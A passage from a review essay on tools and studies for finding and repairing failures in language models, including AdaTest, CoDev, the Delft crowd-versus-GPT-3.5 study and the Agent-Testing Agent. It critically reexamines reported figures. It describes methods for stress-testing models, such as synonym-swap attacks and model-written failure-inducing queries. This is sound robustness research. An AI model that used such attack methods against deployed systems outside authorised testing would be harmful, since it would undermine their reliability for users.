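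This comparison is less controlled because everyone typed first and could use what they had learned about the model when they switched to AdaTest. Ribeiro and Lundberg estimate that learning accounts for a factor of 2.5 at most, based on how much people improved between their first and second topics while typing. Even if learning had that full effect, AdaTest would still be about four times as productive.

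Each participant also role-played someone from the other political side. Six other people judged whether they could imagine posting the statements written for their own side. They approved the statements about twice as often when the tester belonged to that side. So GPT-3 could supply sentences quickly, but it did not make up for a tester's poor understanding of the other side.

Failures per minute also favors searches that stay in one region, because a search that has found failures there can collect many more. *Beyond Testers' Biases* (Yang, Rustogi and colleagues, 2023) looked at how widely people search. Its tool, Weaver, asks a language model for concepts related to the task, such as types of online toxicity or reasons for it, and displays a varied selection as a tree. The tester picks concepts from the tree and uses AdaTest's method to write tests for them. In the control condition,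 people had AdaTest's suggestions but not the tree.

Twenty graduate students used both versions to test whether ChatGPT could identify a writer's stance on feminism or climate change. They found about 11 failures in 25 minutes with either version, but with the tree they identified 57.6% more concepts worth testing, and these fell into 47.7% more clusters of related concepts. Without the tree, they increasingly refined concepts they already had. AdaTest seems better at helping people find more failures in a region where they have already found some than at leading them to a new one.

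The advantage in concepts partly reflects untested ideas, because the count includes five minutes at the end of each session when participants only listed concepts for future testing. Nobody knows how many of the extra concepts contain failures. Weaver also biased what people tested. Its users rarely explored science and engineering careers in the feminism task, perhaps because the tree drew their attention elsewhere.

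With either tool, a person still has to decide what the right answer is, which can be the hard part. *AdaT$^2$* (2026), a paper on testing conversational agents, groups AdaTest and Weaver with CheckList as methods in which people write, filter or label the expected behaviour. Yang and colleagues noticed that their participants sometimes struggled to say whether an output was wrong, but nobody else checked the participants' verdicts. In Adversarial NLI, by contrast, checkers reviewed the apparent failures and rejected about half of them in the later rounds.

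### A repair that made every immigration statement neutral

Ribeiro and Lundberg repaired models by fine-tuning, which means training an existing model further on a small amount of new data. One sentiment classifier based on RoBERTa labelled neutral statements about immigration as negative, so they fine-tuned it on the failing tests with the correct label, "neutral". They mixed in some of the old training data to keep the model from forgetting its original task.

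The classifier now passed those tests. But when the researchers ran the testing loop again, it labelled almost every statement about immigration neutral, including "I am against all deportations" and "I oppose the Muslim ban". They wanted it to label these negative, as a classifier should if its purpose is to detect whether a writer is for or against something. All the new examples about immigration had been neutral, so the classifier could fit them by labelling every statement on the topic neutral. A second round of fine-tuning, on both the old tests and the new negative ones, corrected both kinds of statement.

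Writing about AdaTest, Microsoft acknowledges that the second repair doesn't rule out another shortcut, though a few rounds greatly reduced the number of accidental bugs. A repair can also be too narrow, so that a model handles the subtopics in its new training data but still fails on a neighbouring sentence such as "I have a work visa".

A controlled experiment tested whether these repeated rounds were worthwhile. The researchers ran two RoBERTa models, one for detecting duplicate questions and one for sentiment, on existing CheckList tests. A model failed a topic if it got more than 20% of the topic's tests wrong. The duplicate-question model failed 22 of 53 topics, and the sentiment model failed 11 of 39.

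For each model, they chose six topics with high failure rates and built two repair sets per topic. One set contained 50 examples from CheckList's templates. The other started from five examples and grew through the debugging loop until new failures became hard to find, which took about three rounds for duplicate questions and four for sentiment. The AdaTest sets averaged 41.6 and 55.8 tests for the two tasks, about as many as the CheckList sets. In both conditions, half of the fine-tuning data came from the original training set.

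The AdaTest sets fixed the topics they targeted and some others, and in the vast majority of cases broke none. The CheckList sets often pushed previously passing topics over the 20% line. Both conditions included the same share of ordinary data, so that share alone cannot explain the difference. The AdaTest sentences were more varied, which probably helped, but data from only the first AdaTest round also tended to break other topics, so the later rounds, which caught the overshooting, seem to have been essential.

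The researchers also measured accuracy on ordinary validation data and on one harder outside dataset per task, after repairing all six topics:

| Test | Before repair | CheckList repair | AdaTest repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duplicate questions, ordinary | 91.9% | 91.0% | 91.1% |
| Duplicate questions, scrambled wording (PAWS) | 44.4% | 32.9% | 53.8% |
| Sentiment, ordinary | 76.8% | 76.3% | 75.8% |
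| Sentiment, harder sentences (DynaSent) | 62.0% | 63.0% | 67.0% |

These gains on outside data contrast with the question-answering study by Kaushik and colleagues, in which training on confirmed failures mostly hurt performance on other data. But the repairs were partial. The AdaTest data for duplicate questions fixed 11 of the 22 failing topics, and a "fixed" topic could still have an error rate just under 20%. The repaired model also got nearly half of the scrambled questions wrong, and its small drop in performance on ordinary questions was statistically significant.

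In one of the duplicate-question topics, the model had to learn that "How do I become more patient" and "How do I become less irritable" mean the same thing. CheckList's designers had foreseen that a model might learn only this order, "more" before "less", and had included the reverse. But after training, the model also treated "more British" and "less American" as equivalent, as if any "more" could pair with any "less". AdaTest found this shortcut, which no topic in the CheckList suite tested for exactly.

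AdaTest also helped a team at a large software company whose model picked out tasks from emails and meeting notes. According to Microsoft, the team had spent three months on development, which included CheckList testing and generating training data with GPT-3. Their model had an F1 score of 0.66 on new data. F1 runs from 0 to 1 and combines the share of real tasks the model finds with the share of its finds that are correct. After about four hours with AdaTest, the model scored 0.77, and it improved by nearly the same amount on a second new dataset. Some repairs also caused new errors. After the team taught the model that "the experiment will be run next week" is a task, it wrongly flagged "the event will be attended by the dean". The team used GPT-3 to generate data both before and with AdaTest, so the improvement probably came from AdaTest's loop, although the team already had three months'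 experience with the task.

### CoDev looks for disagreement between two models

Ribeiro and Lundberg stopped each repair when finding more failures became "qualitatively difficult", which depends on the search as well as the model. Khani and Ribeiro (2023), in *Collaborative Development of NLP models*, used a new tool, CoDev, to test the duplicate-question model again on the six topics that AdaTest had "fixed". They quickly found about five more kinds of bug in each topic, with many failures of each kind.

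Some failures came from shortcuts. For example, the model treated a question about becoming "a mysterious person" as the same as one about becoming "someone with no mystery". Other failures showed that the model had learned too little, such as not recognising that becoming blind means losing one's physical vision.

In CoDev, a concept is a set of inputs together with the behaviour a person wants on them, such as "mentioning a religion should not affect sentiment". CoDev trains a local model only on the person's examples of the concept, and a global model on the original training data and every concept added so far. The right behaviour within a narrow area is usually simple, so a few examples are enough to train a decent local model. CoDev then looks for inputs on which the two models disagree. At least one model must be wrong on each of these inputs, so every label the person gives corrects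 at least one of them.

In a small pilot study, a user began with a few labelled sentences, including "Alice practices Islam", which the user wanted a sentiment model to treat as neutral. The global model already got all of them right, so there seemed to be nothing to fix. The local model soon learned to answer "neutral" for sentences about Islam. GPT-3 then wrote new sentences in the same vein, and CoDev selected those that split the two models:

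- For "Alice practices Islam daily", the global model answered "negative". It was wrong, so the user's label became a repair example.
- For "Alice is a radical Islamist", the local model answered "neutral". In the user's view this was wrong, so the label taught the local model where the concept ends.

After each batch, CoDev updates both models and puts examples with large disagreements into the next prompt. The search stops when the models no longer disagree on new sentences. In the pilot, the disagreements moved towards borderline cases of the concept until the users could not say what the right answer was. Stopping at that point is more informative than stopping because a tester has run out of ideas.

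Both models can make the same mistake, and their agreement then hides it. CoDev therefore sometimes samples inputs on which the models agree, but does so less often as the local model improves.

Looking for disagreement can also correct a tester who starts with a skewed set of examples. In one simulation, Khani and Ribeiro used product reviews that mentioned either battery life or the reviewer's skin. They supplied ten examples in which every battery review was positive and every skin review negative. Adding more reviews with the same bias reduced accuracy on the full range of such reviews from 82.6% to 80.7%. CoDev, starting from the same ten, raised it to 94.5%, because GPT-3 began writing negative battery reviews and positive skin reviews, where the two models disagreed. (A highly accurate third model stood in for the user and supplied the labels.)

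Repairing one concept can damage another. After each new concept, CoDev repeats the comparison for earlier concepts and collects labels only where new disagreements have appeared. Khani and Ribeiro tested this on two pairs of concepts that AdaTest had repaired separately. For each method, they checked 50 sentences on which adding the second concept had changed the model's answer. In the pair more likely to conflict, a correct answer became wrong 24 times with AdaTest's data and 7 times with CoDev's. In the other pair, the counts were 18 and 9. Because the sample included only changed answers, these counts don't measure how often the repairs broke correct answers overall.

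The comparison is somewhat unfair to AdaTest as a search method, because CoDev started with all of AdaTest's examples and added to them. More hours with AdaTest might have uncovered some of the same bugs. Still, the result shows developers that a model can seem fixed when tested with one search method and yet have many failures that a different kind of search finds quickly.

### How people form and test a hypothesis

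AdaTest's suggestions resemble what is already in the topic, and the user can't directly ask for something else. In *Supporting Human-AI Collaboration in Auditing LLMs with LLMs* (2023), Rastogi, Ribeiro and colleagues wanted to give people more control. They first watched six researchers who had long studied algorithmic harms test a sentiment classifier while thinking aloud.

These experts drew on what they already knew about language models, for instance by asking for sarcastic reviews, religious stereotypes or sentences with a negation. When they found a failure, they also guessed at its cause and tested the guess. One expert saw the classifier label "My best friend got married, but I wasn't invited" as positive, and suspected that it would misjudge any sentence with a happy first half and an unhappy second half. The expert was moving from a failure case to a failure mode, in the terms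 used here.

The researchers built these habits into a new version, AdaTest++. Users can make requests in plain English or fill in one of five templates, such as "Write a test that is [output style] and refers to [input feature]". They can also mark an answer "Not sure" instead of passing or failing it. Six practitioners from a technology company then each spent 30 minutes using the tool to test either a sentiment classifier or a question-answering bot based on GPT-3. They found 0.83 failures per minute on average. Tests written by the language model produced 80% of the failures in the sentiment task and 64% in the question-answering task.

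In the question-answering task, people began with their own experience. One, who had a children's maths textbook nearby, typed in simple sums. Later in the session, they took more of their ideas from surprising suggestions. One participant was looking for something else when they noticed the bot repeating the question as its answer, and they opened a new folder for that failure. Another, testing the sentiment classifier, concluded that it labelled any explanation of a stigmatised situation as negative. This participant asked for sentences explaining someone's criminal history and found eight failures. They then thought, without help from GPT-3, that religion might share this failure mode, and tried the same idea there.

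People were less careful about checking whether they were wrong. Two participants who thought the bot could not do arithmetic saved the sums it got wrong and ignored the ones it got right. Another looked for bias against Mormons by asking only for sentences that showed it. Without neutral sentences about Mormons, it is impossible to tell whether mentioning Mormons causes the failures. Estimating a region's failure rate also requires counting the passes. Saving only failures makes overshooting more likely too, because the repair set then gives the model no examples of where the new behaviour should stop.

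The AdaTest++ study had no comparison group, and its failure rate is only roughly comparable with those of earlier tools, whose users had narrower tasks and starting examples. *Data-Prompt Co-Evolution* (Lee and Kahng, 2025) later reported a controlled study of a similar loop in which people repair a model by rewriting its instructions instead of retraining it. When a user marks an answer wrong, the tool prompts them for a reason and generates three similar inputs, so they can test the reason before changing anything. The tool keeps all the labelled examples in a growing test set and checks each new version of the instructions against it.

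Sixteen students wrote instructions for moderating online comments, once with this tool and once with a plain editor, for up to ten minutes each time. With the tool, 51.9% of the tests they added exposed a failure, compared with 26.7% of those they wrote unaided, and their test sets were nearly twice as large (14.19 items against 7.94). They then labelled 20 real comments not used in the repair. The model's decisions matched these labels better after the students had used the tool, with an F1 score of 0.69 against 0.56. The tool also suggested rewordings of the instructions, so better testing may not account for the whole improvement. In a separate simulation with fixed moderation rules, however, one repair raised accuracy from 0.403 to 0.502 with the full process, but only to 0.428 without the reason and the similar inputs.

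### Security testers with and without a language model

*Beyond Automation* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared people working with a model against the same kind of people working alone over a full day, which none of these studies did. The participants did penetration testing, in which specialists attack a computer network with its owner's permission to find its weaknesses. Like testing a language model, this is an open-ended search for failures, but the targets were ordinary software, so the size of the effect may not carry over.

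The researchers paired 40 testers by experience and gave one randomly chosen person in each pair access to a language-model coding agent. Everyone had eight hours and an identical copy of the network. Experts checked the findings and gave each one between 1 and 8 points, depending on its severity.

| | With a language model | Without |
|---|---|---|
| Mean score | 65.95 | 26.75 |
| Median score | 56.5 | 13.0 |
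| Highest score | 135 | 158 |
| Findings that only this group made | 58 | 16 |
| People who tested outside the agreed scope | 15 of 20 | 2 of 20 |

The person with the model scored higher in 18 of the 20 pairs, but the best individual result came from someone working without it. The two groups had 46 findings in common. Another 16 came only from the unaided group, and 11 of those were of high or critical severity. An organisation that gave every tester the same model might have missed them.

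Yu and colleagues also ran the model once without a person. It scored 76, more than the average for people who had its help, so much of that group's advantage may have come from the model's own work. But it found nothing on the network's internal machines, where 13 of the 20 people with the model and only 3 of the 20 without it found something. We can't tell from a single run how reliably the model does worse there without a person.

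The model also made testers more likely to target systems outside the agreed scope. The 20 people who used it made 505 such attempts, compared with 8 in the other group. Four of the 20 made most of these attempts. Without those four and their partners in the other group, 11 of the remaining 16 people with the model still made such attempts, compared with 2 of 16 without it.

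## The Delft study: people and GPT-3.5 given the same repair task

In most studies of AdaTest and its successors, a person and a language model shared the work, so it is hard to say how much each contributed. Lippmann, Spaan and Yang (2024), at Delft University of Technology, had people and a model do the work separately in *Illuminating Blind Spots*. Crowd workers wrote one set of repair examples, and GPT-3.5 Turbo, a language model that OpenAI released in 2023, wrote another of the same size by following the same steps. The researchers then retrained copies of the same target models on each set and counted the high-confidence errors that remained. Lippmann (2026) reprints the study in *Synthetic Data for Robust Language Modeling*, a doctoral dissertation defended in June 2026.

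GPT-3.5's examples reduced high-confidence errors by 22.37%, compared with 15.78% for people's examples, at about a twentieth of the cost. The difference in cost is reliable, but the difference in performance depends heavily on how one averages the results. A good part of both reductions came from target models still giving the wrong answer, but with lower confidence.

### What counts as a high-confidence error

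In the Delft workflow, software finds the target model's confident errors and the tester starts by explaining them, whereas players in Beat the Machine had to find such errors themselves. An error counts if the target model's confidence in it is at least 0.65. If software has altered the input, the correct label must also be unchanged.

The 0.65 threshold comes from Lakkaraju and colleagues. It is fairly low for these three tasks, because each has only two possible labels and the model's confidence in the label it picks is therefore never below 0.5. A wrong prediction at 0.66 confidence counts as much as one at 0.99.

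Well-trained classifiers make few such errors on ordinary test data, so the researchers used two attack programs to produce more:

- TextFooler finds the words that matter most to the prediction and swaps them for synonyms that fit the sentence, until the label changes.
- DeepWordBug alters individual characters, which produces something like typing errors.

One sentiment classifier, for example, labelled a message beginning "I'm honestly so sad, you know" as negative with 0.98 confidence. When "dejected" replaced "sad", it labelled the message positive with 0.94 confidence. The researchers read 100 randomly chosen altered texts and found none in which the change affected the correct label.

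### From "haphazard" to "thoughtless"

In the study's main worked example, a film reviewer complains that the director uses stock footage of highways, planes and soldiers in a "haphazard" manner. TextFooler changed "haphazard" to "thoughtless", and the classifier then misclassified the review with high confidence. The tester starts from an error like this and does three things.

In **abstraction**, the tester sees both versions of the text and writes a hypothesis in plain English about why the model failed. The hypothesis should be general enough to cover similar errors. One crowd worker wrote that "Haphazard can be intentional, vs thoughtless is unplanned", and that the new word suggests unwillingness more than lack of ability. GPT-3.5 wrote that the new adjective might change how the director's skill comes across.

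In **extrapolation**, the tester sees an existing hypothesis and proposes a different weakness on the same topic. A crowd worker suggested that the model might fail when "evil" replaces "bad". GPT-3.5 suggested the word "hypocrite", because readers may disagree about whether a character is one.

**Writing an example** means turning each hypothesis into one new labelled training example. For the "thoughtless" hypothesis, a crowd worker wrote a review complaining that the scenes felt "slapped together" by a director who did not bother to try harder. GPT-3.5 invented a film called *Skyward Dreams* and criticised its thoughtless stock footage. For the extrapolated hypotheses, the crowd worker called a film's computer effects "straight up evil", and GPT-3.5 described the hypocritical hero of another invented film.

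The dissertation presents all this as the path from a single error, but the two extrapolated hypotheses seem to have come from other reviews. In an earlier version of the paper, they follow from swaps of "wicked" for "bad" and "horrifying" for "appalling". They also show how hard extrapolation is, since replacing "bad" with "evil" is another synonym swap and the crowd worker had hardly moved beyond the original failure mode.

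The hypocrite review has a different problem. In the part that Lippmann prints, GPT-3.5 describes the hero's behaviour and writes that some viewers may excuse it, but doesn't evaluate the film, so it isn't obvious whether the review should count as positive or negative.

Labels like this one went into the training data as the tester gave them. The researchers put attention checks in the surveys, removed repeated or nonsensical answers, and required at least 40 characters. They also compared texts with samples from the training set using BERTScore, an automatic measure of similarity, and discarded those that scored below 0.5. These filters remove junk and keep examples on topic, but they can't detect a wrong label. The similarity filter may also remove some of the unusual examples that extrapolation is supposed to produce.

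The workflow also never runs the target model on the new examples, so a tester who blames the word "thoughtless" doesn't find out whether the model fails on other reviews containing it. The synthetic examples are guesses about where the model fails, whereas AdaTest's users could see the model's answer to every suggestion. The workflow also produces only one example per hypothesis, while AdaTest's repairs used dozens per topic.

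### Three tasks and two target models

Lippmann and colleagues set the number of new examples at 2% of each task's original training set, half from abstraction and half from extrapolation.

| Task | Dataset | Original training examples | Examples added | Test inputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do two sentences mean the same thing? (paraphrase) | MRPC | 3,668 | 73 | 1,725 |
| Is a film review positive or negative? (sentiment) | IMDB | 25,000 | 500 | 12,500 |
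| Does a sentence answer a question? (inference) | QNLI | 104,743 | 2,095 | 5,463 |

The target models were BERT, with 110 million parameters, and Meta's Llama 2, with 7 billion. The three tasks, two target models and two attack programs made twelve settings.

In each setting, the researchers first attacked the target model on a held-out validation set and collected its high-confidence errors for the testers to work from. After retraining, they attacked the new model on a separate test set. The attack programs searched afresh for changes that would fool the retrained model, but they were the same two programs as before. CoDev's results on topics that AdaTest had "fixed" suggest that a different kind of search could have found many more failures.

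For comparison, the researchers also relabelled the errors already found in the validation set and trained on those, without any hypotheses. The budget was again 2% of the training set.

People and GPT-3.5 got the same instructions, except that people first saw two worked examples. GPT-3.5 saw none because examples made its answers too uniform. In the survey on film reviews, one example gave the cause of the failure as the replacement of "story" with its synonym "narrative", and the other gave it as misspellings such as "thr0ugh". The two attack programs make exactly these kinds of change. The examples probably helped people understand the task, but they also revealed much of the answer and may have discouraged people from looking for other causes.

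### Which average to use

This table shows how much each kind of training data reduced high-confidence errors, calculated from the counts Lippmann reports. The minus sign marks the one case where errors increased.

| Task | Target model | Attack | Errors before | Fall with relabelling | Fall with GPT-3.5's examples | Fall with people's examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paraphrase | BERT | Synonyms | 952 | 4.3% | 10.6% | 56.1% |
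| Paraphrase | BERT | Characters | 936 | 4.1% | 5.8% | 14.3% |
| Paraphrase | Llama 2 | Synonyms | 301 | 8.0% | 50.5% | 52.2% |
| Paraphrase | Llama 2 | Characters | 293 | 8.5% | 44.0% | 52.2% |
| Sentiment | BERT | Synonyms | 1,882 | 8.0% | 34.1% | 19.3% |
| Sentiment | BERT | Characters | 1,682 | 3.6% | 13.9% | 16.1% |
| Sentiment | Llama 2 | Synonyms | 892 | 12.4% | 32.3% | 26.2% |
| Sentiment | Llama 2 | Characters | 810 | 8.4% | 14.9% | 13.3% |
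| Inference | BERT | Synonyms | 1,923 | 6.6% | 20.1% | −5.5% |
| Inference | BERT | Characters | 2,597 | 26.6% | 32.8% | 10.5% |
| Inference | Llama 2 | Synonyms | 879 | 2.6% | 15.7% | 2.5% |
| Inference | Llama 2 | Characters | 952 | 2.4% | 6.5% | 2.9% |
| All errors pooled | | | 14,099 | 9.8% | 22.4% | 15.4% |
| Plain mean of the twelve settings | | | | 8.0% | 23.4% | 21.7% |

The last two rows show quite different leads for GPT-3.5. Its lead is 7 percentage points, close to the headline result, when the errors from all twelve settings are added up, but less than 2 points when the fall is calculated for each setting and then averaged. The dissertation reports both results, with 22.37% and 15.78% in its introduction to the study and 23.43% and 21.68% in its results section. The 2025 workshop version by Lippmann and colleagues gives the same two pairs of figures.

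Pooling gives more weight to settings that had more errors to begin with, while the plain mean counts each setting equally. BERT alone made 2,597 errors on the inference task under character changes, more than the 2,482 in all four paraphrase settings together. People did worst on inference and best on paraphrase, so pooling lowers their overall result.

After retraining, 10,941 errors remained with GPT-3.5's examples and 11,928 with people's, a difference of 987. The difference comes entirely from the two settings with BERT on inference, where people's examples left 1,071 more errors than GPT-3.5's. Across the other ten settings, people's examples left slightly fewer errors (7,575 against 7,659).

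The plain mean also depends heavily on one setting. People reached 56.1% on the paraphrase task with BERT and synonym swaps, but 14.3% on the same task and target model with character changes. Without the first of these settings, the means would be 24.6% for GPT-3.5 and 18.6% for people.

A developer choosing between people and GPT-3.5 as testers would do better to look at the results for their own task than at either average. The pooled figure depends on how many errors the attacks produced, which depends partly on the size of each test set, and the plain mean gives paraphrase, sentiment and inference equal weight. For someone building a sentiment classifier, the relevant results are the four sentiment settings, where GPT-3.5 was ahead in three. People were ahead in five of the twelve settings overall, but four of those were for paraphrase, so the twelve results are not independent.

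It is also hard to know how much of any difference is noise. The dissertation's table gives a single count per setting and no range over repeated training runs. It lists two accuracies for the original BERT model on film reviews, 94.84% and 95.40%, so two runs of what should be the same model apparently differed by about half a point. On the paraphrase task, each retrained model learned from only 73 new examples, so a few unusually good or bad ones could have visibly changed the results.

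### $46 and $1,072

The researchers recruited 168 participants on the crowdsourcing site Prolific and paid them $12 an hour. The human part of the study cost $1,072, while GPT-3.5 produced the same number of hypotheses and examples almost instantly for $46. The budget across the three tasks was 2,668 new examples, so each example cost at most about 40 cents from people and 2 cents from GPT-3.5.

Those totals also appear in the earlier version by Lippmann and colleagues, whose only target model was BERT, so it isn't clear whether they include any new examples written for Llama 2. Neither total seems to include the researchers' own time. Checking every label, as the Adversarial NLI team did for apparent failures, would have added about the same cost to both sets and reduced the ratio between the two totals.

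Even so, the price difference is large whichever average is used. If GPT-3.5's examples were only as good as people's, a developer with $1,072 could have bought about 23 times as many of them. The researchers tried only one amount of data, so it is unclear whether the extra examples would have kept helping.

### Why people did well on paraphrase and badly on inference

Lippmann and colleagues think people do better on tasks that resemble everyday life. Most people have compared two sentences or read a film review, but few have had to judge whether a sentence answers a given question according to a dataset's rules. The researchers read the responses for the inference task and found that several participants had not fully understood it. Their answers stayed in the training data because the filters removed only answers given in bad faith.

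This explanation fits the paraphrase and inference results. It fits sentiment less well, because judging a film review is a very familiar task, and GPT-3.5 still did better in most of those settings. The tasks also differed in how many examples people had to supply. People did best with 73, less well with 500, and worst with 2,095. Recruiting enough careful writers for the larger sets may have been harder. The effect of set size can't be separated from that of familiarity, because set size and task type changed together.

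People's best answers were sometimes better than anything GPT-3.5 offered. In one altered text, "June 15" had become "John 15". A crowd worker recognised a reference to a chapter of the Bible and suggested that it had misled the classifier. GPT-3.5 missed this connection. Lippmann and colleagues argue that a few such insights can make up for many poor responses, and that people therefore do better at their best while GPT-3.5 is more consistent. This is a reasonable guess, but nobody tested it by retraining a model on only the best human examples. Nor did anyone test whether the Bible reference caused the error.

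The participants were crowd workers who had little training, got no response from the target model, and completed the survey in about 25 minutes. Their results give little evidence of what could be done by specialists, such as Dynabench's trained analysts or the experts who helped shape AdaTest++. A developer's own staff would at least understand the task they were testing.

Some participants may also have used ChatGPT. A small minority gave answers that resembled ChatGPT's answers to the same questions, but Lippmann and colleagues could not prove that those people had used it. If any did, the study was partly comparing GPT-3.5 with itself.

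### Wrong nearly as often, but less sure

The number of high-confidence errors can fall either because the model starts answering correctly or because it keeps answering incorrectly but with less confidence.

The second can happen without any repair of the model's judgement. Suppose a two-label classifier picks the wrong label with a confidence of 0.70. Dividing the model's internal scores by 1.5, a standard way to make it less confident, would lower that confidence to about 0.64. The error would no longer count, although every prediction would stay the same.

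The dissertation's appendix also reports accuracy under attack, which is the share of test inputs that a model still labels correctly after the attack. Averaged over the twelve settings, it was 12.6% for the original models, 15.2% for models retrained with GPT-3.5's examples, and 14.2% for models retrained with people's examples. The retrained models therefore still mislabeled about 85% of the attacked inputs.

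GPT-3.5's examples eliminated 641 of BERT's high-confidence errors on film reviews with synonym swaps, but accuracy under attack rose only from 10.2% to 10.4%, a gain of about 30 reviews. For Llama 2 under the same attack, high-confidence errors fell by almost a third, but accuracy also fell, from 21.0% to 18.2%.

Some settings look better, such as film reviews attacked with character changes, where BERT's accuracy rose from 9.5% to 21.4%. In total, GPT-3.5's examples reduced high-confidence errors by 3,158, but the accuracies imply that they reduced errors of all kinds by about 1,600. So at least roughly half of the reduction in high-confidence errors came from errors that the models still made but with less confidence. People's examples reduced high-confidence errors by 2,171 and all errors by about 1,360.

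The choice of measure can reverse a result. People's examples increased high-confidence errors in only one setting, inference with BERT and synonym swaps. But in that setting they also raised accuracy under attack from 8.9% to 14.9%, while GPT-3.5's examples raised it only to 11.7%.

Lower confidence in wrong answers can still be valuable. A company might send every prediction with confidence below 0.65 to a human reviewer, who would then catch many errors that previously went unnoticed. But this works only if the model stays confident when it is right. Otherwise the reviewer must also read many correct predictions. Lippmann concludes that the method improved the models' calibration, meaning how well their confidence matches their chance of being right. But the plots behind this conclusion show confidence only for inputs on which the attack had succeeded. Establishing better calibration would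 also require data on how confidence in correct answers changed.

Accuracy on ordinary inputs, without an attack, stayed within one percentage point of the original, as the researchers say, but it was lower in 22 of the 24 comparisons. The average drop was about half a point for both kinds of example, or about 50 more errors per 10,000 inputs.

The trade may be worth making for a spam filter or a content moderator, whose users deliberately look for wording that gets through. It is harder to justify on this evidence for a classifier that nobody attacks, because the study doesn't report how many high-confidence errors the models made on unaltered text. Real users make typing errors and choose unusual synonyms, but they rarely try dozens of changes until one fools the model. The high-confidence error rate under attack is therefore even further from the rate users will encounter than the tester's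 40% was in the late-negation example.

### A check with planted blind spots

Nobody knows where the blind spots are in natural data, so a drop in errors is only indirect evidence that the new examples filled them. The researchers therefore ran a smaller experiment in which they created the blind spots themselves.

The study used film reviews and an LSTM, an older type of neural network that had not already learned from large amounts of text. To create blind spots, the researchers chose 600 positive and 600 negative words. They trained one model without the reviews that contained the positive words, another without those that contained the negative words, and a third without those that contained half of each. This left each of these three models with roughly a tenth of the original 25,000 reviews. They trained a fourth model on 2,500 reviews picked at random and a fifth on the full set.

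The researchers then wrote hypotheses that precisely described the planted gaps, and asked ChatGPT to write film-related sentences that followed them. They retrained the models on these sentences and attacked the retrained models with TextFooler.

| Original training data | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | High-confidence errors before | High-confidence errors after | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
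| Positive words missing | 75.1% | 74.3% | 4,607 | 1,201 | 74% |
| Negative words missing | 76.6% | 77.4% | 4,394 | 845 | 81% |
| Half of each missing | 74.2% | 74.8% | 9,231 | 2,331 | 75% |
| Random selection of similar size | 78.6% | 78.6% | 3,785 | 2,593 | 31% |
| Full set | 88.0% | 88.0% | 1,725 | 784 | 55% |

The comparison with the random-selection model is the study's best evidence that targeting works. That model had about as little training data as the first three but no planted gap. Its errors fell by 31%, while theirs fell by 74% to 81%.

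The model trained on the full training set, however, had no planted gap for the new sentences to fill, and its high-confidence errors still fell by 55%. A large fall is therefore not enough to show that the examples repaired a particular blind spot, since some of it may come from adding almost any new sentences about films. The full-set model might also have had natural blind spots that the same sentences happened to cover. But its accuracy and the attack's success rate barely changed after retraining, so it seems to have become less confident in its errors without correcting them.

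The accuracy results raise the same doubt about the planted gaps. Retraining changed the model's accuracy on ordinary reviews by less than one point in each case, and in one case accuracy fell. If retraining had taught the model what the missing words mean, one might expect accuracy to recover at least to the 78.6% of the model with a random selection. The attack also succeeded about as often after retraining as before.

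The check also skips the hardest part of the job, which is working out the blind spot from a handful of errors. A real tester may well get this wrong, but the researchers knew which reviews they had removed, so their hypotheses were correct by design.

### Whether the hypotheses did the work

Relabelling reduced high-confidence errors by 8.0% on average in the main experiment. GPT-3.5's examples did better than relabelling in all twelve settings, and people's examples did better in nine. The other three were inference settings, in one of which people's examples did worse by a single error. Lippmann and colleagues take this as evidence that describing a failure and generalising from it is better than correcting known errors.

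But the two methods differ in more than the hypotheses. Relabelling adds texts that the attack programs had altered with odd synonyms and scrambled letters, while the testers wrote new, fluent sentences. New sentences might have helped even if the tester had never seen an error or formed a hypothesis. One reason to suspect this is the question-answering experiment by Kaushik and colleagues, in which fooling the model did not make a question better for training.

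Relabelling may also have had less data to work with. On the inference task, its budget was 2,095 relabelled errors. But in three of the four inference settings, attacks on the test set produced fewer than 2,000 high-confidence errors, and with Llama 2 fewer than 1,000. The validation set was the same size and probably yielded about as many errors.

A stronger test would keep GPT-3.5 as the writer and remove one part of the method at a time. GPT-3.5 could write ordinary film reviews without seeing any errors, then write from the errors alone, and then write from hypotheses that belong to different errors. If all of these worked as well as the full method, the hypotheses would be unnecessary. Lee and Kahng's simulation was a similar comparison, which left out the stated reason and the similar inputs.

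At the start of the study's chapter, Lippmann proposes a comparison with untargeted data augmentation, which adds synthetic examples without regard to the model's failures, but the results include only a comparison with relabelling. The results also don't separate the effects of abstraction and extrapolation, so it is unknown whether asking "what else might fail?" helped. The researchers left the best split between the two for future work.

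Two later papers partly fill the gap, although neither repeats the experiment. Zhang and Pavlick (2025), in *Does Training on Synthetic Data Make Models Less Robust?*, also used Llama 2 with 7 billion parameters. They studied models' known reliance on shortcuts in natural language inference, such as assuming that one sentence follows from another because the two share many words. Fine-tuning on synthetic data didn't necessarily reduce this reliance, but it didn't increase it either. This mildly supports targeting, because it suggests that more synthetic text alone doesn't remove a blind spot. But they measured performance on a test set built around the shortcuts, not confident errors under attack, so their result doesn't settle what untargeted examples would have done in the Delft study.

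*Forewarned Is Forearmed* (Li et al., 2025) provides more direct support. It introduces ReverseGen, a method in which a language model writes queries that make a target model fail, and the researchers turn these queries into training data. They tested it on safety, honesty and mathematics, with target models of 3 to 8 billion parameters. Models trained on this data consistently did better than models trained on human-annotated data or on general model-written data. The Delft study lacks a comparison like the second one. However, the ReverseGen examples were chosen because they caused failures, and the results don't show whether it helps to put the cause into words first.

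### No replication with newer models

Newer models have long since replaced GPT-3.5, BERT and Llama 2, and there appears to be no published replication of the Delft experiment with current models. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey published in October, cites the study for the point that a model that writes training data has its own blind spots, which can keep it from producing informative examples. Lippmann and colleagues had raised this as a possible limitation, and the missed Bible reference illustrates it, but they did not measure how often it happened.

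A current model would probably write better hypotheses than GPT-3.5 did and produce fewer reviews with unclear labels. It could also try each example on the target model and revise the hypothesis when the target gets it right, which neither group of testers in Delft had a chance to do. Crowd workers could do that too, as the writers for Adversarial NLI did, but every extra attempt would add to the $1,072.

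## The Agent-Testing Agent compared with ten human annotators

Unlike the testers in the Delft study, the one in *Agent-Testing Agent* (Komoravolu and Mrini, 2025) holds whole conversations with its target and uses the result of each to decide how hard to make the next conversation. Its targets are agents, meaning language models connected to tools such as web search.

The paper appeared in March 2026 at EACL, a computational linguistics conference. It claims that the Agent-Testing Agent (ATA) finds more diverse and more severe failures than expert annotators, and does so in half an hour instead of ten days. The difference in speed is real, but the claim about failures is much weaker, because the target did well in most of the categories that only ATA tested.

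### From source code to a list of suspected weaknesses

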